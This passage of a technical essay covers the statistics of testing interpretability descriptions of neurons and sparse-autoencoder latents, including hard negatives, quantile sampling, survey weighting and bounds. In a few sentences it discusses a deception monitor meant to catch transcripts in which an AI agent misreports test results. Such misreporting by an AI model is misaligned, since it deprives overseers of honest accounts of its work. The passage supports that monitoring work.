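These samples include only inputs that activate the unit. To test a description, a researcher also needs inputs that don't, known as negatives, and random negatives are usually too easy to tell apart from activating inputs. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE latents are active in less than 0.1% of their dataset. A random negative is therefore unlikely to contain the word that the latent responds to, so it usually can't show whether the latent responds to that word everywhere or only in some contexts.

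*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit from earlier work on neurons that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score for this unit. This description would fail on sentences such as "the bus stop is closed", but a random set of negatives will rarely include one.

A hard negative is an inactive input that resembles the active ones. Templeton and colleagues made some by hand for the "code error" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent fired on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, which ruled out "typos", a label that would have been reasonable from the code examples alone. It did fire on an attempt to divide by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow.

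Making examples by hand is impractical for thousands of latents. In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI suggests using text that activates latents with similar directions to the one under study as negative examples. Such text is likely to be on a similar subject. Neighbouring latents can also activate together, so the researcher has to check that the original latent is inactive on each example.

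The table shows how the choice of test sentences affects the scores of three descriptions of the invented unit. Each test has 50 active and 50 inactive sentences. A description's score is the share of sentences for which it correctly predicts whether the unit fires. The hard negatives are polite blackmail notes. For simplicity, the corpus contains no other demands for payment.

| Description | Top active, random inactive | Random active, random inactive | Random active, hard negatives |
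|---|---|---|---|
| "Blackmail" | 100% | 53% | 3% |
| "Demands for payment" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "Bluntly worded demands for payment" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last column separates "demands for payment" from the correct description. Fifty random negatives would have just a 1.5% chance of including a polite blackmail note. However, a score against hard negatives does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text, because the researcher has deliberately made difficult cases common, so both kinds of score are worth reporting.

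A description also needs a test on examples its writer has not seen, but such a test does not correct the bias from selecting examples by activation. In *N2G*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a model of each neuron from half of its top 20 text examples and tested it on the other half. They acknowledge that this leaves out weaker activations. Their split would put ten of the invented unit's blackmail notes in each half, so the description "blackmail" would pass the test.

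The model that writes a description should also differ from the one that scores it. Oikarinen and Weng warn that if both models make the same mistake about a concept, a wrong description can still get a high score.

### How automated scores changed

The method that popularized automated descriptions relied heavily on top activations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the network and showed GPT-4 the five with the highest activations for each neuron, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). They scored each description by a procedure called simulation, in which GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The score was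 the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on random excerpts alone, and also on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), justifies the mixture on the grounds that neurons fire so rarely that random text may contain too little activity to measure, and that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers everything it does. Even when the test included top-activating excerpts, descriptions of layer 10 neurons scored only 0.147 on average.

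In its announcement of the work, OpenAI says that a score of at least 0.8 means the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This claim is accurate but rather narrow. Huang and colleagues showed that such descriptions often fail to describe the full set of inputs that activate a neuron.

In a 2024 post, EleutherAI reported that descriptions written from top examples were narrow, while those written from the whole range of activation fit weaker examples better. Paulo and colleagues then tested this on more than 500 latents. They scored each description on 100 active snippets, ten from each decile of the latent's activations, and 100 random inactive ones. In detection, a language model predicts whether a whole snippet activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked words in a snippet are the ones that activate the latent. The embedding score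 uses a text-embedding model to measure how similar the snippet is to the description.

| Active examples shown to the writer | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) | Embedding (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Wider sampling gives a real but small improvement on two of the scores, while the embedding score is higher with top activations. Random and quantile samples do about equally well, as expected from the arithmetic above. Paulo and colleagues also found that descriptions based on top examples made it easier to reject inactive snippets but harder to recognise active ones, especially those in the weakest activation bands. A test that used only top snippets would have missed this weakness.

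For individual latents, the choice can matter much more, and top examples can do better or worse than a broader sample. One latent's top examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, with a detection score of 0.74. Examples from the whole range added cushions, the word "buff" and the television heroine Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. For another latent, the top examples led to a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Random examples led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

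Sampling by band has since become common for both writing and scoring descriptions. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used four examples from each of ten quantiles to write descriptions and five from each to score them. It compared SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. In the weak bands, descriptions of transcoder latents stayed more accurate than those of SAE latents, a difference that top examples alone could not have revealed. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling from across the activation range as typical practice.

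Wider sampling has not made the scores stable, though. van der Ben and colleagues measured how much each choice in the procedure contributed to the variation in scores. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw of active examples accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. They also computed a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences between latents. For detection scores, it was 0.75 and 0.85 in the two language models when they changed the model that wrote the descriptions, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they redrew the examples. So a researcher with a limited budget would probably gain more from drawing examples several times than from using a better model to write the descriptions. A small difference in score between two papers means little if they drew their examples differently.

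Negatives have improved more slowly than active examples. *DECODE* (2026), which takes five examples from each of four activation bands, notes that active examples can't test whether a description is specific, but it still draws its negatives at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a more complete design:

| Purpose | Examples per latent |
|---|---|
| Writing the description | Up to 10 top activations, plus 5 from each quarter of the active examples |
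| Scoring it | Up to 50 active examples from across the quarters, and 50 random inactive ones |
| Harder test | Up to 50 inactive examples on which a latent with a similar direction fires |

The examples used to write descriptions come from different articles than the examples used to score them. This is stricter than separating snippets, since two snippets from one article can share names and subject matter. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. Adding top activations to the quantile sample also ensures that the model writing the description sees the extremes, which quantile bands alone can miss.

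Two other studies from 2026 used near misses to test or improve descriptions. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the latent. With the best method's descriptions, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 latents out of 50, where guessing would give 25. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes prompts that should activate a latent and closely related prompts that should not, then revises the description when either group gives the wrong result. The combined score for 100 latents rose from 82.1% to 91.4% over these revisions, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. The agent tried to improve the same kind of score that the researchers reported, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

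### When top activations are enough

Top-activating examples are easy to collect because a program scanning a corpus needs to keep only a short list for each unit. They are also quick to read because they often look alike, which makes a pattern easy to spot. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues got better descriptions from top excerpts than from random ones. Top excerpts can work better even when every random example activates the unit, as with the food latent.

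The case for using top-activating inputs is stronger for SAE latents than for neurons. A latent is exactly zero on most inputs, and removing it there changes nothing, so its effect can't be spread over the whole dataset as it was for neurons in ResNet-50. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the paper on crowd-sourced evaluation, criticises the use of these inputs but suggests that they may describe SAE latents better than they describe neurons, because latents tend to have a single meaning.

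Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples for each of four latents, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the latent's description) to 3 (a clean match). The examples with strong activations all matched the descriptions well, while weaker ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, fired weakly on similar bridges and on other San Francisco landmarks. But the team had picked these four latents because they were easy to describe, so the result doesn't show that strongly activating examples usually match this well.

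The team offers several explanations for the weak activations, with different consequences for labelling. If activation strength reflects the model's confidence that the bridge is present, the top examples give the right label and the weak ones are mostly doubtful cases. The label would also be right if the weak activations came from imperfect SAE training or interference from other latents. But the description may be slightly wrong, in which case the weak examples are needed to correct it. A researcher who looks only at the top examples can't tell which explanation is correct.

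Templeton and colleagues worry little about weak activations because the largest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. This is plausible for a single input, but weak activations can be far more numerous. In the invented corpus, blackmail sentences have an average activation of 9 and reminders have an average of 3, yet reminders account for 83% of the total activation.

Using only the top-activating examples is reasonable when the label is a first guess that someone will test before relying on it. For example, a team searching a million latents for ten that might relate to deception can start from top examples and then test those ten more carefully. The team can still miss a useful latent whose top examples are about something else.

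Choosing inputs by activation strength is also defensible when the claim concerns only strong activations. If an alarm goes off only when the invented unit's activation exceeds 8, the payment reminders no longer matter, and "blackmail" correctly describes everything that triggers it. The researcher should then sample at random from all inputs above the threshold, since the top 20 may differ from the rest. The alarm would still miss 60% of the blackmail, and the researcher could find this out only by separately sampling blackmail sentences.

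Checking any broader claim against a small sample of weaker activations takes little work. If a description fits 20 out of 20 random examples from the weaker half of the active inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 14% of that half. For the invented unit, all 20 examples would be payment reminders, so the first would be enough to show that the label "blackmail" doesn't fit.

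## Weighting the sample and judging its size

A plain average over hard negatives or equal-width activation bands can be badly misleading. In the invented corpus of blackmail and payment reminders, "blackmail" fits five of the 15 sentences drawn from equal-width bands, but only 6% of all the sentences that activate the unit. Weights can correct this, but they make the estimate somewhat less precise.

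### Three ways to compute the weights

To use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a researcher needs to know each input's chance of entering the sample. Let the target population have N inputs, and let π_i be the chance that input *i* enters the sample S. If y_i is the score on that input, such as 1 when a description is right about it and 0 when it is wrong, the estimated average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

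Each of the 200 blackmail sentences had a 5 in 200 chance of selection, so each sampled sentence gets a weight of 40, and the five together represent all 200. The estimator is unbiased because input *i* adds y_i/π_i to the sum with probability π_i and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore y_i, the same amount it would add if the researcher had tested every input.

Often nobody knows these chances. It is hard to say how likely a given web page was to end up in a corpus, for example. A researcher may still know roughly what share of the target population each stratum makes up, and can then use post-stratification. This means averaging the scores within each stratum and combining the averages in the target proportions:

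$$\hat\mu = \sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h$$

Here W_h is the share of stratum *h* in the target population, and ȳ_h is the average score of the sampled inputs from that stratum. In the next example, a team tests a description on 1,000 inputs, mostly from an encyclopedia, but wants to use it on traffic that is mostly chat.

| Stratum | Inputs | Agreement rate | Share of sample | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
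| Encyclopedia | 800 | 0.95 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Chat | 200 | 0.60 | 20% | 80% | 4 |

The unweighted agreement rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. Weighted by the target shares, it is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. The description is therefore wrong on 33% of the target inputs, while the unweighted rate implies only 12%.

The third method, importance weighting, doesn't require strata. If the inputs come from a distribution *q* and the target distribution is *p*, each input gets the weight p(x)/q(x). For any score h(x),

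$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

so the weighted average under *q* equals the plain average under *p*. The weights in the table are ratios of this kind, 0.2/0.8 and 0.8/0.2. When there are no obvious strata, a classifier trained to tell probe inputs from target inputs can supply rough weights. If it learned from equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% probability of coming from the target, the weight is about 0.8/0.2 = 4. This works only as well as the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies.

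All three methods need every target input to have a non-zero chance of selection, so none of them can repair coverage error. Post-stratification also assumes that the sampled chats resemble the target's chats and that the shares are about right. The first assumption may fail if all 200 chats came from one company's support desk. To see the effect of errors in the shares, suppose the team in the example knows only that chat makes up 70% to 90% of the traffic. Each percentage point of chat lowers the estimate by 0.0035, so the agreement rate could be anywhere from 0.635 to 0.705, before sampling error. That range is tolerable, and either end is more useful than 0.88.

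Weights matter greatly for the usual tests of SAE latents, which contain a far higher share of active text than any corpus does. For the detection test, EleutherAI first used 20 random inactive snippets per latent, and Paulo and colleagues later used 100 inactive and 100 active ones. If a description fits 90 of 100 active snippets and 5 of 100 inactive ones, then 90 of the 95 snippets that fit activate the latent, for an apparent recall of 95%. But if the latent is active in only one snippet in a thousand in the corpus, inactive snippets that fit the description are about 55 times as common there as active ones that fit, and the weighted recall is 1.8%. Because this estimate relies on only five inactive snippets that fit, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

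### What weighting costs

The 200 chat inputs in the earlier example determine 80% of the answer, so the estimate is less precise than one would expect from 1,000 inputs. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(800 \times 0.25 + 200 \times 4)^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250} \approx 308$$

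The weighted sample is about as informative as 308 inputs drawn at random from the target. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.72. The unweighted interval, from 0.86 to 0.90, is much narrower but does not contain the true value.

Kish's formula assumes that scores are equally variable everywhere. Here they vary more in chat, where the large weights are, so an exact calculation gives an effective sample size of 287 instead of 308. The approximation is good enough for planning. A team that needs the precision of 400 random inputs would have to collect about 1,300 in these proportions.

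Changing the proportions of the sample would work better. With 200 encyclopedia inputs and 800 chats, the margin of error falls from ±0.054 to ±0.028. The best split, known as Neyman allocation, makes each stratum's sample size proportional to its target share times the standard deviation of its scores. Here that means about 100 encyclopedia inputs and 900 chats, which gives a margin of ±0.027. Most of the gain comes from getting the shares roughly right, so the variances are rarely worth much effort.

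Very large weights are a worse problem, because a single input can then move the whole estimate. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) ran into this in *DeepSample* when they applied survey sampling to the related task of estimating the accuracy of 11 neural networks by labelling only a few inputs from a large unlabelled set. Several of their methods favour inputs that the network seems likely to get wrong, for example those a classifier labels with low confidence, and then divide by the selection probability to remove the bias.

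On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a sample of 200 images drawn in proportion to the classifier's lack of confidence contained about 70 misclassified images on average, compared with about 15 in a simple random sample. But the accuracy estimates were no better than those from simple random sampling, and one two-stage method sometimes produced very inaccurate estimates because the classifier had made some errors with high confidence.

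When selection is proportional to doubt, an image's weight is the average doubt divided by its own doubt. If the average is 0.1 and the classifier misclassifies an image whose doubt is 0.001, that image has a weight of 100. In a sample of 200, that one error would add 50 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Capping the weights prevents such jumps but brings back some bias. Another solution is to draw a fixed share of the sample uniformly, so that no input's chance of selection gets very small.

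Simple random sampling was also the most stable method that Guerriero and colleagues tested. Its error was smallest at the largest sample size for all 11 networks, while several of the more elaborate methods sometimes had smaller errors with fewer inputs than with more. A researcher who only wants an agreement rate may not need anything beyond simple random sampling. Unequal sampling is more useful when the researcher also wants to see the counterexamples, or when the score depends mainly on a few rare inputs.

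### Many tokens from few documents

Text samples can be much smaller than they look even when every weight is equal. A researcher who tests a description on 10,000 tokens may have taken them from 200 documents, 50 from each. Tokens in one document share a subject, an author and a format, so if the description fails on one of them it will probably fail on others. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same document, and *m* the number of tokens per document. The effective sample size is then

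$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 10,000 tokens are worth about 926 independent ones.

| Documents | Tokens from each | Total tokens | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 926 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 962 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Doubling the number of tokens per document adds almost nothing to the effective size. With 200 documents and this correlation, the effective size cannot exceed 200/0.2 = 1,000, however long the documents are. Spreading the same number of tokens over more documents increases it far more.

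The correlation differs between units. It is probably low for a latent that responds to commas and high for one that responds to medical language, because a document is usually medical throughout or not at all. The simplest way to allow for this correlation is to compute one average score per document and treat those 200 averages as the data, because their spread reflects the clustering whatever ρ is.

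Transcripts written from templates have the same problem. If a team generates 500 deceptive conversations from ten scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, the effective sample size is about 20.

### Spending labels where they matter

The crowd-sourced study in *Beyond Top Activations* is the largest use so far of weighting to evaluate descriptions. The goal was to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Paying people to label them all costs about $600 for a single neuron and description. A small uniform sample is cheap but tends to miss the concept. If the concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them, which leaves the correlation undefined.

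The study therefore looked for the best distribution from which to draw images. Write ā(x) and c̄(x) for the activation and the concept label after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation is the average of their product, h(x) = ā(x)c̄(x), under the target distribution *p*, which here gives all the images equal probability. If one draws *n* images from another distribution *q* and weights them by p/q, the variance of the estimate is

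$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{h(x)\,p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{2}\right] - \mu^2\right)$$

where μ is the true average. Only the first term depends on *q*. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{h\,p}{q}\right)^{2}\right] \;\ge\; \left(\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{|h|\,p}{q}\right]\right)^{2} = \left(\sum_x |h(x)|\,p(x)\right)^{2}$$

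The right-hand side doesn't contain *q*, which makes it a floor that no sampling distribution can beat. The two sides are equal when |h|p/q is the same for every image, that is, when

$$q(x) \propto |h(x)|\,p(x)$$

Under this rule, every draw makes a contribution of the same size, so chance has little effect on the estimate. If *h* were never negative, a single draw would give the exact answer. But computing *h* requires the labels that the study is meant to collect.

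The way around this is to use proxy labels. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, guesses whether the concept is present in each image, and the study used these guesses in place of the real labels to decide which images to show people. Four-fifths of the sampling distribution follows the guesses and one-fifth is uniform:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

The uniform part ensures that every image can be selected, including those SigLIP gets wrong, and caps the weights p/q at 5. The final estimate uses the human labels, weighted by p/q, so SigLIP's errors make the estimate noisier but don't bias the weighted averages.

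This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, or about 15 in a simulation without labelling errors. The saving depends on how well the proxy detects the concept. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.99), guided samples of 180 images had an average relative error of 0.09, compared with 0.68 for uniform samples. For the 217 neurons on which SigLIP was little better than guessing, both kinds of sample had errors of about 0.27.

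So guidance helps most when a model that needs little compute could nearly do the labelling itself. It may help less for a team testing a "deception" latent, because any model would struggle to tell from a transcript alone whether an agent's report is false. An alternative that needs no proxy is to draw inputs in proportion to the square of the standardised activation, again with a uniform fifth. This did worse than guidance by SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling. However, inputs that contain the concept but fail to activate the unit would come mainly from the uniform fifth, so a researcher worried about misses should make that part larger.

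People's labels are noisy too. The workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If three workers label each image and the majority decides, about 13% of the images without the concept still get a positive label. For a concept present in one image in a thousand, these false positives would outnumber the correct positive labels by more than 100 to one.

The study therefore computed the probability that the concept is present, given the votes and a prior probability. With a prior of 5%, two positive votes out of three raise the probability to only 15%, and three out of three raise it to 66%. This reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for 1,000 neuron-description pairs.

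Those 1,000 pairs came from 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with descriptions from five methods. Three people judged each of 180 images per pair. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, here limited to one concept each, had the highest average correlation, at 0.21. CLIP-Dissect was second at 0.15, and two newer methods based on large language models scored about 0.11 and 0.10. The linear explanations were the only ones designed to fit the whole range of activations, which probably partly explains their higher score.

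These figures use SigLIP both to set the prior and to choose the images, and the method that produced the winning descriptions also uses SigLIP. With the fixed 5% prior, linear explanations still came first, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank, with scores of 0.126 against 0.102 for the ResNet and 0.102 against 0.093 for the transformer. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The low scores support a safer conclusion than the ranking does. By any of these measures, even the best short descriptions explain little of what a typical neuron in these networks does.

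### Guarantees for a given sample size

The bounds that Yan and colleagues prove show how many inputs a labelling method needs. If the method picks the best of |C| candidate concepts on *n* random inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured agreement rate of every candidate is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The bound has to cover all the candidates at once, because a method that keeps the highest score tends to pick a concept that got lucky. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, *r* is about 0.023. For a single concept fixed in advance it would be 0.014, so searching through 1,000 candidates makes the bound about 70% wider. The number of candidates appears inside a logarithm, and even a million of them would raise *r* only to 0.030.

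Other scores use only some of the inputs. Recall, for example, uses only those that have the concept, so their number replaces *n* in the formula. The next table applies the bounds to 10,000 inputs, again with 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence. The unit activates on 500 of the inputs, including all 10 that have the concept.

| Score | Inputs that count | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 10,000 | 0.023 |
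| Precision | 500 | 0.10 |
| IoU | 500 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | about 10 | 0.73 |

(The paper defines the quantities in its formulas for precision, recall and IoU as shares of the probe set, but the bounds make sense only if one reads them as counts.)

A bound of 0.73 is almost uninformative for a score that runs from 0 to 1. To bring the bound on recall down to 0.10, a researcher would need about 530 inputs with the concept. If one input in a thousand has the concept, the researcher would have to label about 530,000 random inputs or find a way to sample at random from the inputs that have it.

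The small bound for the agreement rate is little help with rare concepts. Two concepts that each occur in 0.1% of inputs can differ in agreement rate by at most 0.002, so a bound of ±0.023 is too loose to distinguish them. Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another score when AUROC converges too slowly for a rare concept. Among the scores in the table, IoU is a better choice than the agreement rate because it converges reasonably fast in their simulation of a rare concept and passed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks.

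The same inequality holds for a weighted agreement rate with fixed weights if we replace *n* with Kish's effective sample size. For the 800 encyclopedia inputs and 200 chats, the bound would be 0.073 if they were a random sample of the target, but it is 0.13 after weighting.

### Resampling the probe set

A proven bound has to hold in the worst case, so it is often wider than necessary. Yan and colleagues also propose a bootstrap to estimate how stable a label is. They draw inputs from the probe set with replacement to make a new set of the same size, label the neuron using that set, and repeat this 100 times. They then collect the concepts chosen as labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

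For example, if the top label is "bird" in 60 runs, "feather" in 25, "branch" in 12 and "sky" in 3, the first two account for only 85 runs. Adding "branch" brings the total to 97, so the neuron gets a set of three possible labels. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose sets were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A set of labels shows uncertainty that a single label leaves out, and any labelling method can produce one if it is run 100 times.

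Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and beats all the others by a fixed margin. It also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, each wrong with probability at most *p*. Independence is hard to accept because all the runs reuse one probe set. If *p* is 0.001 and the set accounts for exactly 95 runs, the formula gives a chance below one in ten million of missing the right concept. But an unlucky probe set, which could occur with probability 0.001, would mislead most of the runs at once. The concept sets are useful for measuring stability, but their stated probabilities are probably too optimistic.

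With text, the researcher should resample whole documents instead of tokens. Resampling tokens counts 50 tokens from one document as 50 separate pieces of evidence, which makes the labels look more stable than they are.

The bootstrap has the same main limit as the bounds. Both assume the probe set is a random sample from the target population, so they measure sampling error but can't detect coverage error. On the invented news corpus, "quotation" would beat "concealment" in all 100 runs, yet "quotation" has an IoU of only 0.06 on the agent transcripts.

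### When no counterexample turns up

Sometimes a description makes no mistakes on the whole sample. The true error rate may still be above zero, and a shortcut called the rule of three gives its upper limit. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* random inputs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. After 300 inputs without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To get below 0.1% takes 3,000 inputs.

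A clean result on random negatives can be weak evidence. In the earlier test of an SAE latent, the description fitted 90 of 100 active snippets and 5 of 100 inactive ones. Even if it had fitted none of the inactive ones, by the rule of three it could still fit up to 3% of all inactive text. Because the latent is active in only one snippet in a thousand, recall could then be as low as 3%.

Unequal weights raise the limit further. If the description had made no errors on the 800 encyclopedia inputs and 200 chats, the limit without weighting would be 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But all its errors could be in chat, where the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. Since chat makes up 80% of the target, the overall error rate could be 1.2%. Using the effective sample size of 308 gives a slightly low limit of 1.0%. With zero errors, it is safer to calculate the limit from the stratum with the largest weight.

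The rule also assumes that the researcher chose the description before looking at the test inputs. If ten inputs with the concept all activate the unit, the upper limit on the share of misses is 26%. If the researcher picked the description from 1,000 candidates because it did well on those same ten inputs, the limit rises to 63%. Testing the chosen description on fresh inputs avoids this increase.

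The deception monitor described earlier was supposed to catch at least 90% of transcripts with a misreported test result and to go off on at most 1% of the others. If it makes no mistakes on the sample, 29 transcripts with a misreport are enough to support the 90% figure at 95% confidence, and 299 without one are enough to support the 1% figure. Each group has to be a random sample from its part of the target population, so 29 transcripts of the same few coding tasks would be much weaker evidence. If one transcript in a thousand contains a misreport, finding 29 by random sampling would mean reading about 29,000 transcripts.

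A good monitor would also often fail a test this small. One that catches 95% of misreports has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. With one miss, the team would need 46 misreports to support the same claim, so it makes sense to plan for a larger sample from the start.

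## Natural, controlled and synthetic inputs

Reweighting the inputs in a probe set can correct their proportions, but it can't separate two properties that always occur together in the set, like "doctor" and "male" in the translation example. To separate them, a researcher has to write inputs that have one property without the other.

Natural inputs come from a corpus or from real traffic. They show what a unit does in use, but they contain confounds. To make controlled inputs, a researcher varies chosen properties and holds the rest fixed. This separates the confounds, but the unit may behave differently than it does on the inputs the network normally receives. A program generates synthetic inputs, and it may adjust an image until it strongly activates a unit, or write new text to a specification. Vision neuroscientists had to choose between natural and artificial stimuli long before anyone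 labelled the latents of a language model.

### How the stimulus changes a receptive field

Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to particular patterns of light in a small part of the visual field. A neuron's receptive field is a map of what raises or lowers its response. In 2004, Stephen David, William Vinje and Jack Gallant estimated the receptive fields of monkey neurons from three kinds of stimuli. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005) describes the experiment in detail.

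| Stimuli | Spatial pattern | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Films imitating what a neuron receives as the eye explores a still scene | Natural | Natural |
| Rapid sequences of natural images | Natural | Random |
| Rapid sequences of striped patterns (gratings) | Random | Random |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of timing, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the spatial pattern. The team estimated a separate receptive field from each kind of stimulus, and each field predicted responses to its own kind better than responses to the others. Timing affected the estimates strongly, and the spatial pattern affected them more subtly. The patterns that excited a neuron stayed much the same whether the images were natural or not, but the patterns that suppressed it changed.

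A living neuron may adapt to what it is shown. A network with fixed weights doesn't, but a simple description of one of its units can still change with the inputs. If a unit computes x², for example, the best-fitting straight line to its activations has a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2.

### The 2005 exchange

*Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays in its December 2005 issue. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued that natural stimuli are vital because the goal is to understand how the brain processes natural input, and most existing ideas came from simple artificial stimuli. Carandini et al. give a fuller version of the argument, starting from the point that in a nonlinear system, responses to simple stimuli don't guarantee correct predictions for combinations of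 them. Nobody can test every combination, so it makes sense to test natural scenes, where the important nonlinear effects are most likely to appear.

Rust and Movshon (2005) replied in *In praise of artifice* that natural images are too poorly understood to serve as the main tool. The features in these images are correlated, so when a neuron fires at an image, it is hard to tell which feature it responded to. They wanted physiologists to build models with bars, gratings and other artificial stimuli, and to keep natural images for testing the models.

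They also pointed out that researchers had discovered every major extension of the standard model of these neurons with artificial stimuli. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most experiments had used artificial stimuli, so most discoveries would likely have come from them even if natural stimuli worked just as well.

The two sides also interpret poor predictions differently. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, recorded from 72 neurons in two macaques watching natural films. A traditional linear model predicted 21% of the variance that was not noise, and a better one predicted 40%. Supporters of natural stimuli took the unexplained 60% as a sign that experiments with artificial stimuli had missed something important. Rust and Movshon argued that such results did not point to anything new, because the models fitted to natural scenes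 left out known mechanisms such as adaptation to contrast. The data could not settle the matter until somebody fitted a model with all the known mechanisms.

Later results have favoured each side on different questions. Talebi and Baker, as summarised in xcorr's *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012), found that receptive fields estimated from natural images predicted responses to other kinds of stimuli better than those estimated from white noise or flashed bars. But *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026) reports that a natural film did not reveal the scale at which cells in the retina combine light. Natural scenes vary little at fine scales, so blurring the film's fine detail hardly changed the predictions, whereas blurring white noise did change them. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (2019) warns that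 a large set of natural images can misrepresent basic visual phenomena, and uses simple artificial patterns to correct a model of vision.

Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, thinks researchers who use either kind of stimulus want to characterise a system over a wide range of inputs that engage its normal mechanisms. Random noise covers the space of possible images evenly, but it almost never contains the particular image that a selective neuron needs. Natural images are more likely to make such a neuron respond. Random text has the same problem as random noise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random string has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of containing a given three-token phrase at a given position.

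Rust and Movshon made an exception for neurons with complex properties in unknown circuits, where natural stimuli may be the best or only way to begin. Nearly every unit in a language model fits that description, so both sides would start with natural inputs and disagree about what to do next. This disagreement is also less pressing for networks, because running another thousand inputs takes very little compute and the unit's response has no noise.

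### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one property, so any difference in activation must come from that property. Over *n* pairs, the average effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{+}) - f(x_i^{-})\right]$$

where x⁺ has the property and x⁻ lacks it. Templeton and colleagues used the same idea when they put the misspelling "rihgt" first into code and then into English prose.

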